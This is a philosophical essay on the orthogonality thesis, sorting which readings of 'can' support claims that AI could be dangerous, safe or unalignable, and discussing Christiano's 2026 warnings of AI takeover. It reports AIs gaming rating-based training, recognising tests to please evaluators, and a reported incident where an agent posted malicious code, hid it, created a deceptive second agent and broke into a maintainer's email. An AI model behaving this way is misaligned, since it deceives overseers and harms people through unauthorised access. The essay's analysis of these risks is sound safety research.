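The logical reading is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals if "guarantees" means that a brilliant agent with a bad goal would be a contradiction. Most guarantees are less strict. Dropping an egg from a roof onto concrete guarantees that it will break, even though it is logically possible for the egg to bounce. Someone who thinks that the laws of nature will make every superintelligence good is claiming this less strict kind of guarantee. To refute that claim, "a superintelligence could be bad" has to mean that the laws of nature allow it. In general, the "could" claim has to hold fixed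 the same facts as the guarantee. One exception refutes either kind of guarantee, so the argument doesn't need the claim that an AI can have *any* goal. For human levels of intelligence, a real person such as Shirō Ishii can serve as the exception.

A second conclusion is that a dangerous superintelligence could exist. "Dangerous" here means that it would do great harm if it got the chance, as a caged tiger would.

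There could be a superintelligence whose goal would lead it to do great harm if it got the chance. Any such superintelligence is dangerous, so a dangerous superintelligence could exist.

If "could" means only that the idea is consistent, the argument is valid, but its conclusion that a dangerous superintelligence could exist is no reason to worry, since dragons could exist in that sense too. People who give this conclusion as a warning mean that one could exist under our laws of physics, so they need the nomological reading, but they don't need to show that anyone is able to build one.

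The next conclusion is a prediction, that the systems developers are now building are likely to be dangerous.

> These systems will probably be capable of doing great harm. If they are capable of it, their training will probably have given them goals that would lead them to do it. So these systems are likely to be dangerous.

No reading of "can" could replace "probably" in this argument. On the training reading, an AI can have a bad goal if some run of the method would produce one, even though that may be only one run in a million. Even with "probably", the argument is not quite valid, because both premises can be probable when the conclusion is not. If the first premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the second has a 70 per cent chance given the first, the chance that the systems are dangerous is only $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. With 80 and 70 per cent, it is 56 per cent. So anyone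 who predicts danger has to say roughly how probable each step is.

Optimists conclude that people can build a safe superintelligence.

If certain people are able to build a superintelligence with a good goal, and a superintelligence with a good goal would be safe, then those people are able to build a safe superintelligence.

This argument depends on the practical reading, and on the builders knowing what to do. They must also be able to give good goals to a superintelligence, not just to build one and to give good goals to other AIs. Someone may be able to ride a bicycle and able to play the violin without being able to do both at once. Similarly, a company that can give its chatbots a kind character may lose that ability once its systems become much more intelligent.

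Arbital's entry presents the orthogonality thesis as a key premise of the claim that building a nice AI is possible. The thesis contributes only the claim that such a design exists to be found. The entry also limits "nice" to kinds of niceness that people could spell out if offered enough money.

A good goal is not necessarily safe, either. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might accept them, though they add that extinction need not involve harming anybody. The optimist therefore has to use "good goal" to mean one that is good for the people who are alive.

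The gloomiest conclusion is that alignment, the task of giving AIs goals that fit what people value, is hopeless.

One argument that alignment is hopeless is that people will not be able to give a superintelligence a good goal, whatever methods they come to have.

The argument that building a good superintelligence is hopeless rests on a "cannot" claim, and the order of strength for "cannot" claims is the reverse of the order for "can" claims. The weakest premise that would suffice is that people cannot build one in practice. The claim that physics or logic forbids one is much stronger. The orthogonality thesis is a "can" claim, so it supplies none of these premises. If "any goal" includes good goals, the thesis even counts against the view that physics or logic forbids a good superintelligence. The best support for hopelessness would be a failure of the thesis for good goals in particular,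 which Paul Christiano worried about in his comments on Arbital's entry.

Pessimists usually use the thesis in another argument: an AI can have any goal, and hardly any goals are good, so we will never give it a good one. But someone who knows how to find a good goal may do so easily, even if they would be unlikely to pick one by chance. The owner of a bicycle lock opens it every morning because they know the combination, although only one in 10,000 works.

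Nobody yet knows whether any current approach would let people control a superintelligence. *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), the introduction to a podcast interview, gives Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of doing so. Several approaches together could still have better odds. If there were three independent approaches, each with a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be $1-0.6^3\approx0.78$. The real figure would be lower if the approaches tended to fail for the same reasons, as they may well do.

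| Conclusion | Weakest sufficient reading | What the argument also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals | Logical (nomological, if the guarantee comes from the laws of nature) | Nothing more: one exception is enough |
| A dangerous superintelligence could exist | Nomological | A goal that would lead to harm |
| The systems developers are now building are likely to be dangerous | None | Probabilities for what the systems will be able to do and which goals training will give them |
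| People can build a safe superintelligence | Practical | Builders who can combine great intelligence with a goal that is good for people |
| Alignment is hopeless | A practical "cannot" | The failure of every method that people could come to have |

### Why danger is easier to establish than safety

Suppose that people would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new superintelligence has a disastrous goal, and that the true chance is 5 per cent. The superintelligence is then too dangerous to build, even though it has a 95 per cent chance of turning out well. Establishing these odds is enough to show that it is dangerous, but showing that it is safe would require establishing that the chance of a disastrous goal is no more than 1 in 1,000.

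We judge aircraft the same way. If one flight in 1,000 crashed, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would lose about one aircraft a day. Everyone would call its aircraft dangerous, even though any given passenger would almost certainly land safely.

AI is dangerous if bad goals arise with some non-negligible probability, even if its builders could not have produced those goals on purpose. Assured safety requires builders who can produce good goals reliably, since nobody can rely beforehand on getting a good AI by accident.

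The difference grows with the number of attempts. If each superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of a bad goal, independently of the others, the chance that all of the first 100 have good goals is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37 .$$

This calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because 99 good superintelligences might be able to restrain a bad one. It also assumes that each system turns out good or bad independently, which is doubtful because systems that share a training method may share its flaws. In that case, a bad outcome would be rarer but might affect all of them at once, leaving no good ones to restrain them.

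How sure builders can be of an AI's motivations also depends on what they can test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025) describes what it would take to control an advanced AI's motivations well enough to stop it going rogue, even on "dangerous inputs", which are situations where going rogue would succeed. The first of its four steps is to ensure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs. Builders can test this directly, but they can't test dangerous inputs in the same way, because an AI that failed the test would cause a real disaster.

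Builders learn less from testing an AI on safe inputs if the AI can recognise the tests. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said in a Toronto lecture that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Suppose builders are 90 per cent confident that their AI has a good goal, and that every AI with a good goal passes their test. If only a tenth of AIs with bad goals pass, a pass raises the builders' confidence to about 99 per cent. If all the AIs with bad goals pass too, because they recognise the test, a pass leaves it at 90 per cent.

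The asymmetry comes from comparing possible danger with guaranteed safety. It reverses when someone claims that superintelligence will certainly be a disaster, because an opponent then needs to establish only a small chance of a good outcome. The asymmetry therefore supports arguments for caution, but it doesn't show that alignment is hopeless or that bad goals are easier to produce than good ones.

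### Defending one claim and using another

Critics often accuse defenders of the thesis of making a motte-and-bailey argument. In such an argument, someone wants others to accept one claim, the bailey, but retreats to a safer claim, the motte, when challenged.

Critics say that defenders use an easily supported claim, that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, to protect two bolder ones. The first is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, so caution is wise until we are very confident that it won't be. The second is that intelligence and goals are almost entirely unrelated, so AI is nearly certain to be unfriendly.

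Defenders reply that the thesis was only ever about which agents are possible, and its wording supports them. Arbital's entry calls it a claim about the space of possible designs and says it implies nothing about which AIs researchers would want to build. But the accusation is about how people use the thesis, and its definition can't answer that. If someone has used the thesis to predict disaster, pointing out that it only concerns what is possible shows how little it supports the prediction.

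Whether someone makes the mistake that the critics describe depends on the claim they are answering. Suppose Ann says that a superintelligence is bound to be good, because anything so clever would see that kindness is right. If Ben answers that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, he contradicts her directly and needs only the possibility claim. Now suppose Ann says that AIs will probably be good, because developers train them on human writing and reward them for being helpful. The same answer would be a mistake here, because Ann never denied that a bad superintelligence was possible. Ben needs evidence that training is likely to go wrong, and if he had it, he would hardly need the thesis.

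A fair way to test a pessimist's case is to remove the thesis and see how much of the argument remains. Carlsmith's worry about AIs that only pretend to be good would remain, because it rests on which kinds of AI would score well in training. Gallow's calculations about random desires depend on the thesis, but he says openly that he is adding an assumption to it, so he isn't equivocating either. One philosopher can defend the possibility claim while another predicts disaster on different grounds without either of them equivocating, though some versions of the accusation treat a whole community as a single speaker.

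Arbital's entry on the orthogonality thesis calls it a key premise of the claim that if people try to build a nice AI and fail, the AI "will not automatically decide to be nice". This claim has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It could mean that the AI's intelligence wouldn't guarantee that it becomes nice, which the thesis supports. It could also mean that the AI will stay as it is, which is a prediction about nearly every failed attempt and depends on the entry's separate argument that agents protect the goals they already have.

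### Refuting one claim and rejecting another

Critics of the thesis make the reverse mistake when they conclude that it is false because training favours certain goals. Heylighen's remark that the thesis "does not apply" to language models could easily be read as making this argument. Even if a training method always produced human values, that would not be evidence that physics or logic rules out a paperclip maximiser.

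This mistake is probably less harmful than the defenders' mistake. A critic who shows that ordinary training reliably produces decent AIs is wrong to call this a refutation of Bostrom, but the result is more useful to know than whether Bostrom was right.

Aaronson is a borderline case. He imagines an AI that has mastered human moral philosophy to deceive people, but never uses this learning to question its order to make paperclips. "I acknowledge that this is possible," he writes. "I deny that it's trivial." He rejects the practical version of the thesis because he thinks education can make people morally better.

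Aaronson answers the objection that some Nazis had doctorates by saying that most of them were second-rate scholars. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the only exceptions. A single exception would refute the claim that great intelligence cannot go with terrible goals, but Aaronson is claiming only that the two don't usually go together, so he has not confused the two theses.

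Aaronson's case is borderline because "the practical version" covers more than one claim. Moral education is a good counterexample to the claim that learning never improves any mind's goals, but it is a weaker example if the claim is about AI. Most students already care a little about fairness and about other people's pain, and a good education extends those concerns. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no such concerns to extend. An AI trained on human writing might have some, which would make the comparison with students much better. Whether Aaronson is right about AI therefore depends on which concerns training gives it to begin with. People who report simply that he rejects the orthogonality thesis leave out the qualification "practical", which makes his position defensible.

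### Does "intelligence" change its meaning too?

Müller and Cannon accuse the standard argument about AI risk of equivocating on a different word. In slightly simplified form, the argument is this:

> 1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
> 2. An AI with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
>
> So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

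They think both premises are true if interpreted charitably. But they find the claim about control plausible only for general intelligence, which includes reflecting on goals, and the claim about goals plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which doesn't. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the argument is invalid. They add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the thesis would then hold only for that part.

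One reply is to drop the word "intelligence" and speak instead of an AI that outdoes people at predicting and planning in nearly every field. People would plausibly be unable to control such an AI, and this description includes nothing about reflection on goals. Arbital's entry takes this approach, arguing that redefining "intelligence" would not make a powerful agent any weaker.

Müller and Cannon answer that planning so widely already requires general intelligence. Programs that play chess or Go better than any human are no threat, because they plan only moves on the board. A program that could think about electricity supplies and human opponents, like their imaginary AlphaGo+++, should also be able to question the point of winning.

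They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The general may realise that it is better to lose a battle to win the war. But this example supports their opponents, because the general gives up one goal to serve another and never questions whether to win the war. A paperclip maximiser could likewise abandon a factory, or stop making paperclips for a century, if that led to more paperclips in the end. In another of their examples, an adult playing chess lets a child win. The adult can do this because she already cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game.

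Müller and Cannon also consider a repair on which the AI sees that its goals are wrong but is not motivated to act on this. They object that such an AI might have no motivation at all, that a superintelligence without motivation may or may not be possible, and that such a system might not be a threat. They also think this repair makes the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. These objections treat a lack of moral motivation as a lack of all motivation. An AI that knew paperclips were worthless and still wanted only paperclips would be highly motivated. It would also be an example of what is possible according to the thesis, so the repair relies on the thesis.

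The charge of equivocation fails against an argument that uses "intelligence" to mean prediction and planning throughout. But that argument has another gap, which would remain even if everyone agreed on what intelligence is. It goes from the premise that an AI *can* have any goal to the conclusion that there is a real threat, without the further premise it needs, that bad goals are reasonably likely. Müller and Cannon make this step in their own exposition by writing that a superintelligence "may have more or less any goal", which could be about what is possible or about what we should expect.

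If Müller and Cannon are right that minds with a wide view of the world tend to revise foolish goals, this further premise is less likely to be true. They agree that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do very serious, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Christiano's warning in Toronto

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world as humans do now. People would have as little chance of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the US military. He put the risk at "something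 like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

A week later he told Patel he thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers pressed ahead without precautions. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if development did not slow. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply a more than $0.10/0.33\approx 30$ per cent chance that a superintelligence developed at full speed would take over. No reading of the orthogonality thesis is enough to derive such a probability.

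Christiano's reasons concern what developers are doing. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes his and Geoffrey Hinton's criticism of training AIs on people's ratings of their answers, a method Christiano helped invent. This training rewards an AI for getting a high score rather than for helping people, and AIs are learning to game the scoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports two more reasons. AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, which suggested to Christiano that progress was very fast. He also thought AI companies' security was so weak that if the companies slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead.

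Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

> There is a substantial chance that developers will soon build AIs that could overpower people. There is also a substantial chance that current training will give those AIs goals that lead them to do so, and a substantial chance that nobody will notice or slow down in time. So there is a high risk of a takeover.

Christiano's warning is an expanded version of the argument that the systems now under development are likely to be dangerous, and it depends on the same kind of evidence. If the orthogonality thesis were true on the logical reading, but training reliably produced AIs that wanted to help, most of his reason for alarm would disappear. His warning would still stand if the thesis were false and no superintelligence could want paperclips or most other things, as long as superintelligences could want high scores and training often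 made them want exactly that. The warning requires some dangerous goals to be possible, but far fewer than all goals.

Years earlier, Christiano disputed Eliezer Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence in the thesis, but said that he didn't consider their disagreement especially important and that he might be the more pessimistic of the two about controlling AI.

At the lectures, Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came closest to the thesis when he said that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things". Taken literally, this remark supports only the conclusion that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Field presents it as the core issue, next to the forecast of a takeover, and a reader could easily take it as the reason for the forecast.

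Christiano gave an example of training going wrong. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete a difficult task. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to argue its case, and broke into the maintainer's email.

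This incident proves that current methods can produce an AI that deceives people who obstruct it. It is weaker evidence about final goals, because the agent was pursuing a task people had given it and may have had no goal beyond that task. A single case also can't establish how often such incidents happen, and Christiano's estimate depends on how often they would happen in far more capable systems.

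In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a discussion between two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50 per cent likely that a burst of AI progress would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that present ones mostly seem nice.
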